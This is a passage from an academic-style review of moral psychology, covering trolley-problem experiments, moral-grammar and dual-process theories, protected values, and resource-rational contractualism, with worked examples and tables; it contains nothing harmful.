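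The war experiment supports the mechanism claim, but the decoy effects count against the version that Guzmán and colleagues propose. In their theory, the rightness function doesn't depend on which options are available. If people scored A and B in this way and picked the higher score, adding a third plan that was worse than one of them wouldn't change their choice. To explain the decoy effects, the theory would also need an account of how people form the scores, perhaps one that includes the easy comparisons that Hao and Lewis describe.

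The results also count against some versions of the separate-structure view. If most people held an absolute constraint against killing civilians, most would have refused every bombing, but only 14% did so in the baseline framing, and 36% when the soldiers were volunteers. The choices between the two switches count against the idea that most people are firmly committed to the distinction between foreseen harm and harm used as a means. The results fit much better with the view that people balance several values case by case, which would lead us to expect both the compromises and some instability in how people strike the balance.

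None of the results supports the authority claim, because GARP tests only for consistency. A participant who would bomb any number of civilians to save one more soldier passes GARP perfectly, and so does one who would let any number of soldiers die to spare one more civilian.

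## Judging by acts, rules and refused trades

Someone who ranks outcomes cares about an act only for what it brings about. On several rival accounts, people first work out what someone did, then check it against a rule, and may never compare outcomes. The most explicit version comes from the legal scholar John Mikhail, whose *Universal moral grammar* (2007) models moral knowledge on knowledge of a language. A speaker can hear at once that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people condemn the push off the footbridge in much the same way.

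### From a story to a verdict

On this theory, a listener who hears about the trolley unconsciously takes these steps:

1. She puts the events in order of time.
2. She works out which events cause which, and fills in anything the story leaves out.
3. She marks the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing one is good.
4. She infers the agent's intentions. Unless she has evidence to the contrary, she assumes that he is aiming at the good effect. Anything that has to happen for him to achieve it is a means, and any other effect he foresees is a side effect.
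5. She classifies the act, for example as killing or as battery (harmful contact without consent), and applies the rule for acts of that kind.

The rule forbids killing and battery but has an exception, which philosophers call the doctrine of double effect. The exception permits an act if the harm is a side effect and not a means or a goal, the good outweighs the bad, and the agent has no morally better option.

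In the switch case, throwing the switch diverts the trolley from the five to the man on the side track. The five would be saved even if the side track were empty, so the man's death is a side effect. Five lives outweigh one and the bystander has no better option, so he may throw the switch. In the footbridge case, the shove makes the man fall, his body stops the trolley, and the five survive. They would die without the collision, so hitting the man is a means. The exception therefore doesn't apply, and the listener doesn't go on to compare five deaths with one.

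A modeller could reproduce these verdicts by ranking outcomes with intended killings below all others, so the theory competes mainly with the mechanism claim. Mikhail's best argument is against theories that explain the verdicts by emotion. Bartels (2008) summarises it in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* as the point that people have to interpret a story before it can upset them. Mikhail also varied the causal structure of trolley cases and found that people's verdicts respond to fine distinctions, such as whether a harm is a means or a side effect.

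The survey by Awad and colleagues gives the theory mixed support. It included a third case, the loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five and the trolley stops only because it hits a man standing there. Across the 42 countries, an average of 81% of participants endorsed the sacrifice in the switch case, 72% in the loop and 51% on the footbridge. The order was the same in every country, which Awad and colleagues attribute to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. But the man on the loop is a means to saving the five, just like the man on the footbridge, so the rule should forbid both sacrifices. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the death on the loop is intended or merely foreseen. That may explain the high approval in the loop case, but not why about half the participants endorsed pushing the man off the footbridge.

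In countries where people find it harder to form new relationships, participants endorsed fewer sacrifices in all three cases. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice someone makes a person look trustworthy, which matters more where friends are hard to replace. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices in a horticultural population in Nicaragua. A universal grammar could explain why the cases come in the same order everywhere, but not how many people approve in each place.

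### Learning to dislike an act

Greene's dual-process theory began with brain scans in 2001. Dilemmas like the footbridge produced relatively more activity in areas linked to emotion, and dilemmas like the switch produced more in areas linked to working memory and deliberate control. Greene inferred that the thought of harming someone up close causes a strong negative reaction, which usually outweighs the reasoned case for saving more lives. On his account, throwing a switch causes no such reaction, so people follow the reasoned case.

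Emotion can't be the whole explanation, though. Bartels describes Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon's objection that circumcising a son is also a close-up bodily harm, but people whose culture has no rule against it don't judge it wrong. They proposed that people have moral rules, some of which are backed by strong feelings. In one of their cases, a virus will kill billions of people unless someone pushes the large man. Most participants (68%) said that pushing him would break a moral rule, but only 24% said it would be wrong, all things considered. So people can think an act breaks a moral rule without judging it wrong overall.

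The original theory also implies that approving a sacrifice should take longer than rejecting it, because reasoning has to correct an initial reaction. But Baron (2025), in *Are Moral Judgments Rational?*, describes a meta-analysis of 26 experiments that accounted for people answering slowly whenever they are torn. Where both answers were equally likely, approving took no longer than rejecting. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, Greene accepted that these dilemmas don't set a fast process against a slow one. He still thinks two distinct processes are at work, mainly because of studies of brain damage. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, mention patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who lack normal guilt and empathy and approve of sacrifices more often.

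The psychologist Fiery Cushman replaced the division between emotion and reason with one between two kinds of learning. A model-based system works out what each act would lead to and picks the one with the best result. A model-free system stores a single value for each act in each kind of situation, based on how it turned out before. Railton (2017), in *Moral Learning*, gives the example of someone who goes down to the cellar to replace a dead light bulb and flips the light switch on the way. The person knows the light won't come on, but flipping that switch has always worked before.

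In the simplest version of model-free learning, the stored value Q changes a little after each experience:

new Q = old Q + α(r − old Q),

where r measures how good or bad the result was and α sets the speed of learning. Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for violent shoves, every shove she sees counts as −10, and α is 0.1. After twenty shoves, Q is about −8.8. Her model-based system gives pushing the man off the footbridge a value of 4, for a net saving of four lives. If she adds the two values, pushing scores −4.8 and she judges it wrong. She has no such history with railway switches, so throwing the switch scores 4. Even if she then saw a shove with a value of 4, Q would only rise to about −7.5.

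Cushman and colleagues found that people dislike pulling the trigger of a fake gun pointed at an experimenter's face, or hammering a trouser leg that they know contains only a plastic pipe. Neither act can hurt anyone, so people seem to dislike the act itself rather than its outcome. On this account people do maximise some kind of value, but part of an act's value comes from how acts of that kind turned out in the past.

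### The same aversion as a mistake or a reason

The aversion to pushing looks like a mistake if it works like the habit with the cellar light. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls moral rules that usually work but fail in some cases "moral heuristics", by analogy with the rules of thumb people use to judge probabilities. Baron adds that some of these heuristics become principles, such as "do no harm", which people apply knowingly because they believe them to be correct.

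One of Baron's main examples is omission bias, the tendency to accept a larger harm from doing nothing rather than a smaller harm from acting. In the 1980s, the whooping cough vaccine could cause a very similar illness, though much less often than it prevented whooping cough. In a laboratory study, many people didn't want such a vaccine for themselves and also opposed requiring it for the public. Baron finds it odd to call a choice rational for each individual but immoral for the population.

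His best evidence comes from people's own assessments of the consequences. In one experiment, 39% of participants said they would vote for a large petrol tax to reduce global warming. Of those who would vote against it, 48% thought it would do more good than harm. Of that 48%, 85% objected that the tax was unfair and 75% that it would harm some people. Voting against a tax is not the same as judging it morally wrong, but these are moral reasons, and they outweighed the voters' own ranking of the consequences.

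The voters weren't necessarily wrong. Someone can believe that a tax would do good overall and still think it unjust to people who have to drive a long way to work. Baron measures such answers against utilitarianism, which he doesn't try to defend in detail. He argues that even people who reject that standard should want to know how much good they give up by following their rules. That is fair, but they could know this and still choose to follow them.

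Another of his experiments reveals a mistake without relying on utilitarianism. Participants judged a tax system in which couples without children pay more than couples with children. When the difference was described as a surcharge on childless couples, most people thought it was too high for the poor and too low for the rich. When the same difference was described as a bonus for couples with children, they thought it was too low for the poor and too high for the rich. They therefore wanted the same gap to be both smaller and larger, which no view of fairness can justify.

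Railton thinks the aversion to pushing is more like knowledge than habit. On his account, people learn from experience about the motives behind acts as well as their results, and they use this to simulate new cases, so their intuitions are learned estimates of expected value. He doubts that a stored aversion to shoving explains the footbridge verdict, because such aversions fade when they stop being useful. People would stop flipping the switch for a cellar light that had been broken for weeks, but philosophers who have thought about the footbridge for years still feel that pushing is worse.

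Railton tried some new cases on his ethics students. In Beckon, someone can stop the trolley by beckoning to a large man, who will step onto the track and die. In Wave, waving will get five workers off the track, but a sixth man will also respond and step in front of the trolley. In Bus, a suicide bomber is about to board a crowded bus, and pushing a large man onto him will kill them both but save five passengers. He also asked the students whether they would trust a friend less for having acted.

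| Case | Is the man a means? | Does the agent use force on him? | Said one should act | Would trust the friend less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | No | No | 85% | 18% |
| Wave | No | No | 87% | 13% |
| Loop | Yes | No | 90% | Not reported |
| Beckon | Yes | No | 42% | 79% |
| Footbridge | Yes | Yes | 41% | 78% |
| Bus | Yes | Yes | 70% | 20% |

Mikhail's rule correctly separates Beckon from Wave, but it also forbids acting in Loop and Bus, where most students approved. An aversion to using force doesn't explain the verdicts in Beckon and Bus. Trust matches the verdicts much better, since most students distrusted the friend only in the two cases where most of them rejected the act.

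Although 41% of the students thought they should push the man off the footbridge, 78% would trust a friend less for doing it and none would trust the friend more. Some of those who favoured pushing presumably distrusted a person who would go through with it, so thinking the act wrong doesn't seem to explain all of the distrust. This was an informal poll of 30 to 45 students who saw one another's results, and Railton doesn't claim that it replaces a proper experiment. By the end of a term, 56% of students favoured pushing, so the footbridge verdict was also less stable than his argument suggests.

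Railton also cites studies in which people who endorsed pushing scored higher on psychopathy scales. But in a standard dilemma, someone who wants to save as many lives as possible gives the same answer as someone who doesn't mind killing. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer describe a method that separates them by adding cases in which the sacrifice would achieve very little, for example by only sparing other people mild discomfort. Measured this way, people with more psychopathic traits tend to be less sensitive to both consequences and moral rules. The earlier correlation is therefore poor evidence that people who push out of concern for the five are callous.

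Even if willingness to push is a bad sign about someone's character, that is a reason to distrust him, and it isn't obviously a reason for him to let five people die. Railton doesn't treat it as decisive. But his reply changes what would show that the aversion is an error. A learned estimate is most reliable in cases like those a person learned from. Real bystanders can hardly ever be sure that a body will stop a trolley, but philosophers stipulate that it will. If people's aversion merely reflects the usual uncertainty, it should weaken once they fully accept the stipulation. If it remains, they may be objecting to something other than the likely results. Railton's account also supports the separate-structure view less than it seems to, because an idealised chooser would want good estimates of expected value too.

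### Values that people protect from trade

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca coined the term "protected values" in 1997 for values that people say they would not trade for anything. To identify them, researchers ask, for example, whether causing a fish species to go extinct is acceptable, acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or "not acceptable no matter how great the benefits". The last answer indicates a protected value. In one study's scenario, opening a dam would save 20 fish species upstream but kill two downstream. People with a protected value were less likely to open it, and some would not cause the loss of even one species to save the 20.

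The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls such values sacred and contrasts them with secular values, like money, which people exchange freely. Trading a sacred value for a secular one is taboo, and people may be outraged that someone even considered it.

Many of these values are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner asked about acts such as cutting down all the trees in an old-growth forest, and allowed more than one answer. 38% of the time, participants said they could not imagine any situation in which the act was acceptable. They accepted a general rule with exceptions 28% of the time. Only 9% of the time, they said that exceptions exist but people can't recognise them, so it is best never to act, which is the answer a cautious utilitarian might give. When researchers asked people to think hard about possible exceptions, most people found some.

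Baron concludes that such rules seem absolute only because people haven't reflected enough. But the legal philosopher Charles Fried, whom Bartels quotes, denies that right and wrong are always a matter of degree, even though he accepts that someone might kill an innocent person to save a whole nation. A rule could exclude all weighing of benefits in ordinary cases and give way only in a catastrophe. On that view, a person who concedes an exception is recognising the limit of her rule, not admitting that she was weighing benefits all along.

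Bartels tested how much such verdicts depend on what people focus on. He gave 71 students 14 dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to stop soldiers from finding and killing everyone in a cellar. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means a definite yes, the average answer was 0.45. It rose to 0.54 when 20 people were at risk instead of six, and fell to 0.37 when the description dwelt on the baby's struggle to breathe, though these details didn't change who would live or die. Students who agreed more strongly with abstract rules against harm were also less willing to act, so their answers reflected principles as well as momentary feeling. But Bartels asked students what they would do, and someone may think she ought to smother the baby while knowing that she couldn't.

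He then had 48 students rate officials who faced choices like the one about the dam. One official caused 80% of the threatened harm by acting, and the other let all of it happen. The students first rated the officials separately on a scale from 1 to 8. They gave the one who acted an average of 5.39 if they had no protected value at stake and 4.30 if they did. About two months later, 32 of the same students rated both officials side by side and clearly preferred the one who acted, whether or not a protected value was at stake.

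In the side-by-side ratings, students disapproved slightly more of doing nothing when they had a protected value. Bartels's explanation is that people who hate killing fish also hate losing fish, so they can care more than others about both the rule and the consequences. How the question is asked then determines which concern prevails, much as in the reversals Landy and colleagues found.

### What a refusal to trade could mean

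Someone who answers "no matter how great the benefits" could have any of several attitudes. For example, a health official who could save money by letting one more patient die might give a life a very high but finite weight. She would then accept the trade if it saved enough money, even if nobody will ever offer her that much.

An infinite weight has stranger implications, which hardly anyone believes. Two deaths would be no worse than one, since both are infinitely bad, and a one-in-a-million chance of a death would be as bad as a certain death.

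Lexical priority avoids this result. The official compares the number of deaths first and considers money only if the numbers are equal, as alphabetical order depends on the second letter only when the first letters match. She never trades a life for money, but she prefers one death to two and a small risk to a large one. But if she applies the same priority to risk, she must also spend any sum to reduce the chance of a death by one in a billion.

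Two options are incommensurable for a person if she ranks neither above the other and doesn't rank them equally either. Philosophers test for this by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose she can't choose between a policy that saves more lives and one that leaves patients in better health, and the first then becomes one euro cheaper. If she still can't choose, she hadn't ranked them equally, because the saving would have broken a tie.

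Finally, she may refuse to answer because she objects to the comparison. She might have a ranking but think it wrong to consult it.

| Attitude | Offered ever larger savings for one more death | Choosing between one death and two at the same cost | Torn between two life-and-death policies, one of which becomes slightly cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| High finite weight | Eventually accepts | Prefers one | Picks the cheaper |
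| Infinite weight | Never accepts | No preference | No preference |
| Lexical priority | Never accepts | Prefers one | Picks the cheaper |
| Incommensurability | May reach no verdict | Prefers one | Still can't choose |
| Refusal to answer | Objects to the offer | Prefers one | Objects to weighing the price |

Her opinion of a colleague who spent all afternoon weighing the options would also help show which view she holds. She might admire the colleague if she finds the options incommensurable, but if she objects to the comparison she would be appalled, even if the colleague reached the right answer. Testing Fried's view also requires the same person to judge many cases with different numbers at stake. On that view, the numbers should make no difference to her below the point of catastrophe. The higher average that Bartels found with 20 people at risk doesn't settle this, because it could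 come from a few students whose personal limit lay between six and 20.

A recent Dutch experiment on organ transplantation tried to measure the aversion to taboo trades directly. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026), in *Do we say what we do?*, had 651 people choose between policies that differed in deaths on the waiting list, patients' quality of life and the increase in everyone's monthly health premium. In simplified form, their model gives a policy the value

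β(v − c − tT),

where v is the value in euros of its health benefits and c is the increase in the premium. T is 1 if the policy is cheaper than an alternative but worse for patients, and otherwise 0. The penalty t is what people would pay to avoid such a trade, on top of what they would pay for the health benefits themselves.

Participants in the control group would pay €3.72 a month to prevent 100 deaths and €21.09 to improve patients' quality of life from moderate to good. The average penalty was one cent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it was €3.79 among religious participants and −€2.90 among non-religious ones. The negative penalty means the non-religious participants chose the cheaper, deadlier policies more often than their other answers would predict.

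Other participants first read a warning that people tend to overstate what they would pay in hypothetical choices. With this warning, the gap between religious and non-religious participants shrank from €6.69 to less than €2 and changed direction. Smeele and colleagues conclude that reflection reduced the religious participants' penalty and left the others largely unaffected, but their coefficients imply that the penalty among non-religious participants rose to about €1.40 with one version of the warning and €2.00 with the other. This rise was about as large as the fall among religious participants with the first version, and larger with the second. Because the two groups moved towards each other, the result is weak evidence that religious participants had been exaggerating.

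A penalty of a few euros is far from an absolute refusal to trade, but the experiment could hardly have detected such a refusal. The model estimates a single penalty for all religious participants and a single penalty for all non-religious participants, so the average would hide a minority who never trade. The range of prices was also too narrow. The premiums of any two new policies differed by at most €15, and their death tolls, if they differed at all, by at least 200. When quality of life was equal, anyone willing to pay more than €7.50 to prevent 100 deaths should always have chosen the policy with fewer deaths, just as someone who gave lives lexical priority over money would. Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that standard models may not distinguish a strong valuation from a principled refusal.

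Participants also had to pick a policy in every question. Baron favours questions that force a choice, because people asked whether each option is "acceptable" can say yes to both or to neither. A utilitarian would see this as a flaw in the question, but on the separate-structure view, researchers need to know when people give those answers.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let participants skip a dilemma. In their model, a person who notices that a rule and the consequences conflict skips the dilemma if she fails to resolve the conflict. If she resolves it, she follows the consequences with probability C/(C + N), where C and N are the strengths of her tendencies to judge by consequences and by norms. If C is 0.6 and N is 0.3, this probability is two-thirds. Their validation study favoured this format over one that forces an answer.

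Participants in these experiments are told to skip when they are uncertain, so a skip mostly signals doubt. In a study of taboo trades, it could equally be a protest. To tell which, a researcher could offer the person who skipped a slightly better version of one option, and then ask what she thinks of someone who had put a price on the lives involved.

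## Moral rules as shortcuts to agreement

People sometimes follow a rule without weighing harms and benefits, even though the rule exists because of its benefits. A driver stops at a red light on an empty road without asking whether crossing would hurt anyone, and roads are safer because drivers do this. Some researchers think many moral rules work the same way. They agree with defenders of the separate-structure view that people often judge by rules. Like defenders of the rational-plus-error view, they also think moral judgement approximates a rational ideal, but they take that ideal to be an agreement among the people affected rather than one person's ranking of outcomes.

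### The cost of thinking

The position rests on resource-rational analysis, the method behind Hao and Lewis's explanation of decoy effects. A researcher first asks what problem a mental process solves and what the ideal solution would be. She then estimates how much time, information and computation each way of approximating that solution would take, and predicts that people will use the one that best balances accuracy against the resources it requires. *Advancing rational analysis to the algorithmic level* (2020), a reply to critics of the method, presents it as a way to understand how people think, why they differ and how they could improve.

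Suppose a rule of thumb takes no effort but gives the wrong answer in one case out of ten, while careful thought is always right but takes 3 units of effort. If a mistake is as bad as spending 10 units of effort, the rule loses 1 unit on average and is the better choice. If a mistake is as bad as spending 100 units, the rule loses 10 on average and careful thought is better. Someone who follows the rule in small matters and deliberates about large ones is therefore resource-rational, although she will make some avoidable mistakes.

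### The ideal bargain

*Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, applies this method to moral judgement. Contractualist theories base right and wrong on what people would agree to. Philosophers usually use them to explain how people ought to judge, but Levine and colleagues use theirs to explain how people do judge. They think the main problem morality solves is how people with conflicting interests can make choices that affect one another. The ideal solution is the bargain those people would strike if they could all negotiate.

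To show what such a bargain looks like, they use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. Rational bargainers choose the agreement with the highest product of gains,

(U₁ − d₁)(U₂ − d₂),

where U₁ and U₂ are the two people's utilities under the agreement and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities if the talks fail. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second, and neither gets anything without an agreement.

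| Tokens for the first and second person | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | $0 | $20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 and 7 | $3 | $14 | 17 | 42 |
| 5 and 5 | $5 | $10 | 15 | 50 |
| 7 and 3 | $7 | $6 | 13 | 42 |

Giving the second person everything maximises the sum, but the first person would have no reason to agree to it. The product is highest when they get five tokens each, which most people would probably call fair. If the tokens were worth $200 each to the second person, every product would be a hundred times larger, so the equal split would still have the highest. Nash's solution therefore doesn't require comparing one person's utility with another's, which Harsanyi's observer has to do.

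The split does depend on what each person could get elsewhere, and people with poor alternatives get less. If the first person could earn $4 by walking away, the product of their gains would be highest when she got seven tokens and the second person got three.

Bargainers who follow Nash's solution still maximise a function, but it belongs to the pair and changes whenever one of them gets a better alternative. Nash's solution is also not the only standard of a fair agreement. If failing to settle would leave the landlord and the tenant with nothing, the product of their gains is 25 for the 5–5 settlement and 21 for 3–7, whether or not 10–0 is available. The arbitrator who switched to 3–7 when 10–0 disappeared must have used another standard. Levine and colleagues acknowledge other bargaining solutions and use Nash's mainly as an illustration, though they cite experiments in which people who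 worked together divided the proceeds much as it predicts.

### Cheaper ways to reach an agreement

People can't meet to negotiate every decision. Levine and colleagues propose that people save effort in two ways. One is to imagine a negotiation, or reuse the result of an earlier one, instead of holding a real one. The other is to settle many cases at once, by agreeing on how much weight to give each other's welfare or on a rule for a whole class of acts. Combining these options gives nine methods. The examples of them are adapted mostly from the article.

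| What the agreement covers | Real negotiation | Imagined negotiation | Stored result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case | Friends agree how to split a taxi fare | A hungry worker asks himself whether a colleague would let him take a snack from her desk | A student expects no penalty for lateness because the teacher ignored it last time |
| Weights on people's welfare | A health agency debates how to share out treatment | A man asks himself whether a favour would show his friend that he values her enough | Parents who always treat their children equally cut a cake to please each of them equally |
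| A rule for a class of acts | Fishermen agree on limits to their catch | A woman asks herself what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same | People leave other people's property alone |

On this account, adding up welfare and obeying a rule against harm are both shortcuts to an agreement. A rule saves effort only if it is neither too specific nor too general. The rule "don't steal from the woman in the floral dress at this café today" is always right, but it is so specific that it is hardly ever useful. "Don't do anything" is general enough to apply everywhere, but it is usually wrong.

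Others, including Baron and Greene, have treated moral rules as shortcuts to the greatest total welfare. Levine and colleagues think promises fit their own view better. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house can't break the promise just because a stranger would benefit slightly more from her help. She needs the friend to release her, or good reason to think that he would.

They also describe a kindergarten teacher who gives great weight to his pupils' welfare at work and much less when he visits his elderly parents in the holidays. An agreement about what his job requires can account for this difference, but fixed weights on particular people, like those in the utility function of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, can't.

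A utilitarian could reply that everyone is better off when people keep promises and teachers concentrate on their pupils. In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, a commentary on the article, Lloyd objects that Levine and colleagues overstate how many judgements the rival theories struggle to explain. The examples show only that an agreement could have produced these rules.

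The theory also implies that a community's rules are evidence of what its members want. Levine and colleagues imagine a traveller in a village with two wells. Anyone may take unlimited water from the nearby well, but only one bucket a week from the distant one, or one a day if they are pregnant or sick. The traveller can infer that the distant water is scarce and better, perhaps cleaner, without seeing anyone choose between the wells.

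The trolley cases are harder for the theory to explain. If the six people could negotiate on the spot, the man on the bridge would refuse to be pushed, because he would lose his life and gain nothing. The man on the side track would likewise refuse to have the trolley diverted towards him. If they instead agreed on a rule before they knew their positions, they would probably accept both sacrifices, for the same reason as Harsanyi's observer. Either way, the theory alone doesn't explain why people approve of pulling the switch more often than pushing the man.

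### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied one of these imagined agreements in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. MIT News' *How we make moral decisions* describes a scenario from the study in which a fisherman called John could start using a new hook that catches more fish. If everyone in his village used it, there would soon be no fish left in the lake.

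Most participants thought John could use the better hook if nobody else wanted to. If others wanted to use it but were holding back, participants tended to think it was wrong for him to use it. John alone would do the same harm in both cases, so that harm can't explain the difference. A rule against taking advantage of other people's restraint could explain it, but that is also a rule the villagers would probably agree on.

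The question has to be "What if everyone felt free to do that?" because "What if everyone did that?" would make it wrong to become a dentist, since a village of dentists would starve. Few people want to be dentists, so leaving everyone free to become one doesn't raise the same problem. The researchers also found that children as young as four can reason this way, as MIT News reported, so it doesn't depend on studying ethics. The later theory predicts that people use the same question to decide which rules to adopt, but Levine and colleagues leave that test to future work.

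### Painting the neighbour's house

In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether people decide when they may break a rule by imagining a negotiation, a process called virtual bargaining. In their story, a rich stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property, from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants saw one offer, between $100 and $1 million, or a threat to kill Hank's son if he refused. They judged ten kinds of damage and said how much Hank would owe the neighbour for each. Another 100 people estimated how much an owner would demand to allow the damage.

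Participants approved more often when the offer was larger and less often when the owner would demand more. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither result. Maximising total wealth predicts both, but it doesn't explain how much participants thought Hank owed. Many said half the money offered. Others said roughly what the owner would demand, or the whole offer if that was less. A negotiation could plausibly end in any of these ways.

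However, 59.7% of participants rejected every request they saw. Levine and colleagues suggest that these people were following a strict rule, but each participant was offered only one amount, so someone who refused every request when offered $100 might have accepted some for $1 million.

A second experiment, with 163 people, gives a better idea of how many would refuse a large sum. Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of Steve, a stranger he had no way of contacting. He had also read about Carol, whose house someone had repainted by accident. Asked to choose the most moral option, 41.7% of participants said Hank should refuse and 42.3% said he should accept and pay Steve. About 10% wanted him to pay both Steve and Carol, and nobody wanted him to pay only Carol. Only 1.8% wanted him to give the money to charity, which would presumably have done the most good.

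These answers count against both impartial maximising and general kindness, because neither would give Hank a reason to favour Steve over Carol. But participants could have reached the same answers by applying a simple rule that people must pay for the damage they cause.

The third experiment makes that explanation less likely. Hank could again earn $1 million by painting his neighbour's house. Some participants read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree, while others read that he was unreasonable and would probably refuse, even if he thought the deal would leave him better off. The first attempt, with 145 people, was inconclusive. In a repeat with 582, participants were clearly more likely to say that Hank should paint the house and share the money if the neighbour was reasonable. The damage was the same in both versions, so a rule about paying for damage doesn't predict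 the difference.

Participants therefore cared about what this particular neighbour would accept, and many respected a refusal that no rational bargainer would give. This makes it harder to treat their judgements as approximating what ideally rational people would agree to. The experiment is also weaker evidence that people simulate negotiations, because participants learned from the story whether the neighbour would probably agree.

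When people imagine a negotiation, they may imagine one that suits them. Mullen and Bauman (2026), in *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism*, point out that real negotiators overestimate how fair their own positions are and how far others will agree with them. They add that when a procedure is fair, people often accept an outcome they would otherwise reject, which a theory about the value of outcomes misses. Levine and colleagues had already conceded in the 2024 paper that someone might persuade himself that his neighbour secretly wants bleach on his lawn. A defender of the rational-plus-error view could accept all this and call the self-serving part a bias. The correct judgement would then match what the neighbour would really accept.

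### Ethical theories as ways to save computation

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) extends the idea of limited thought to whole ethical theories. A judge who can do only a fixed amount of thinking has to trade breadth, the number of people and links between them she keeps track of, against depth, the number of steps ahead she follows the consequences. In a simple case of the paper's formula, tracking b people and links for H steps takes b(1 + H) units of thinking. With 120 units, she could track 10 of them for 11 steps or 40 for only two.

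Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways of spending this budget. Utilitarians consider as many people as possible and add up their welfare. People who follow rules save effort by excluding some options before they compare the rest. Contractualists consider few people but trace the effects on each of them a long way, and judge an option by how the worst-off person fares. Virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions and don't look ahead at all. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions caricatures but think the differences help explain why people who share values can still disagree.

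They define moral regret as the value that is lost when someone with limited resources picks a worse action than an unlimited judge would:

R = M(a*) − M(a).

Here M is the total welfare that follows from an action, with later welfare counting for less, a* is the best action, and a is the action the limited judge picks. In the paper's example, a moderator wants to reduce polarisation in a network of two extremists, two moderates and one user who connects them. She can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connecting user.

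| Steps ahead considered | Value of sanctioning extremists only | Value of sanctioning the connecting user too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

When a moderator sanctions the connecting user, extreme views quickly stop spreading, but the sanction also causes resentment that slowly reaches everyone. A moderator who looks two steps ahead chooses this sanction and has a regret of about 0.32, the difference between the two values in the last row. A moderator who treats the extremists and the connecting user as a single group makes the same mistake however far ahead she looks, because she can't sanction them separately.

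The mistake is clear in this example because M is fixed in advance. M is also fixed in advance when Kanwal and colleagues compare ethical theories. It adds up welfare, which is the utilitarian standard, so the other theories can only be better or worse ways of meeting that standard. If M counts only lives, the woman who refuses to push the man off the footbridge has a regret of four lives. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not arguing for any particular values, and they could include the wrongness of pushing in M. But if they gave it enough weight, her regret would be zero, so calculating regret can't settle whether she is making a mistake.

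### Choosing the ideal and the costs

Levine and colleagues also have to choose an ideal before they can call a rule a shortcut to it. Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is morality for?* (2026) that resource-rationality can be combined in the same way with other moral theories, including versions of consequentialism and mixtures of several goals. A rule such as "keep your promises" could be a shortcut to an agreement or to the greatest total welfare. Evidence that people use rules that save effort doesn't show which, so researchers need cases where the two ideals favour different acts. Hank's option of giving to charity created one such case, and the answers favoured agreement. But that was one unusual story, and two-fifths of the participants wouldn't break the rule at all.

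The effort of thinking is just as hard to measure. Suppose someone keeps following a rule of thumb when a mistake would lose them 100 units. This is irrational if the effort of thinking carefully is equivalent to losing 3 units, but rational if it is equivalent to losing 12. If nobody has measured that effort, an observer can make almost any bias look optimal by choosing a suitable number. In the 2024 paper, Levine and colleagues come close to doing this when they suggest that participants who refused every offer may have been imagining a bargain but giving great weight to following rules. That could be true, but the same explanation would fit any refusal.

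A better test is to change the situation and see whether people change their method. The theory predicts that they will think harder when the stakes are higher, when the situation is more unusual, or when they expect to gain from renegotiating a rule. Most participants let Hank damage the property to save his son's life, but anyone who gives some weight to consequences would do the same. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) objects that people prefer some kinds of judgement to others and that automatic judgements persist, which suggests that computational capacity alone doesn't determine which method people use.

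### People and animals who cannot bargain

A worker with no other way to survive might accept terrible pay and conditions. The deal makes both sides better off, and Nash's solution predicts that the employer will get most of the benefit. Many people still think the employer is exploiting the worker. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue that explaining such judgements requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest. Mullen and Bauman add that a complete theory would have to address whether the existing distribution of power and resources is just.

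Levine and colleagues accept that many people see a wrong here and that the simplest form of their theory doesn't explain it. They also set aside judgements about acts with no victim, such as eating forbidden foods, and parents' sense of duty to their children, which they think probably comes from evolution. In their reply to the commentaries, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), they acknowledge that the critics have clarified the theory's limits, and they use the objections to revise it.

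The original article gives a partial answer about exploitation. A person who is strong in one negotiation may be weak in the next, so people agreeing on general rules for a society may prefer rules that protect whoever is weaker. This explains equal rights well among people who could change places. It works less well for someone who is sure of staying rich, unless the theory adds a veil of ignorance, as in Rawls or Harsanyi. But a veil that hides people's positions makes them impartial by design, so their bargaining no longer explains the equal rights.

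Animals and future generations are a more serious problem. Lloyd argues that the theory can't easily explain ordinary judgements about either. A hen can't offer a farmer anything in return for better treatment or refuse to deal with him, and no farmer expects to become a hen. People could agree to protect hens because they care about them, but the protection would depend on how much the bargainers care. Many people think cruelty to a hen would be wrong even if nobody cared. The theory could instead include the hen in the bargaining, with someone to speak for her. That would change the result completely, because any agreement that left her with no gain would have a product of zero. Nash's formula doesn't determine who takes part, so somebody has to decide that before the bargaining starts.

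## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

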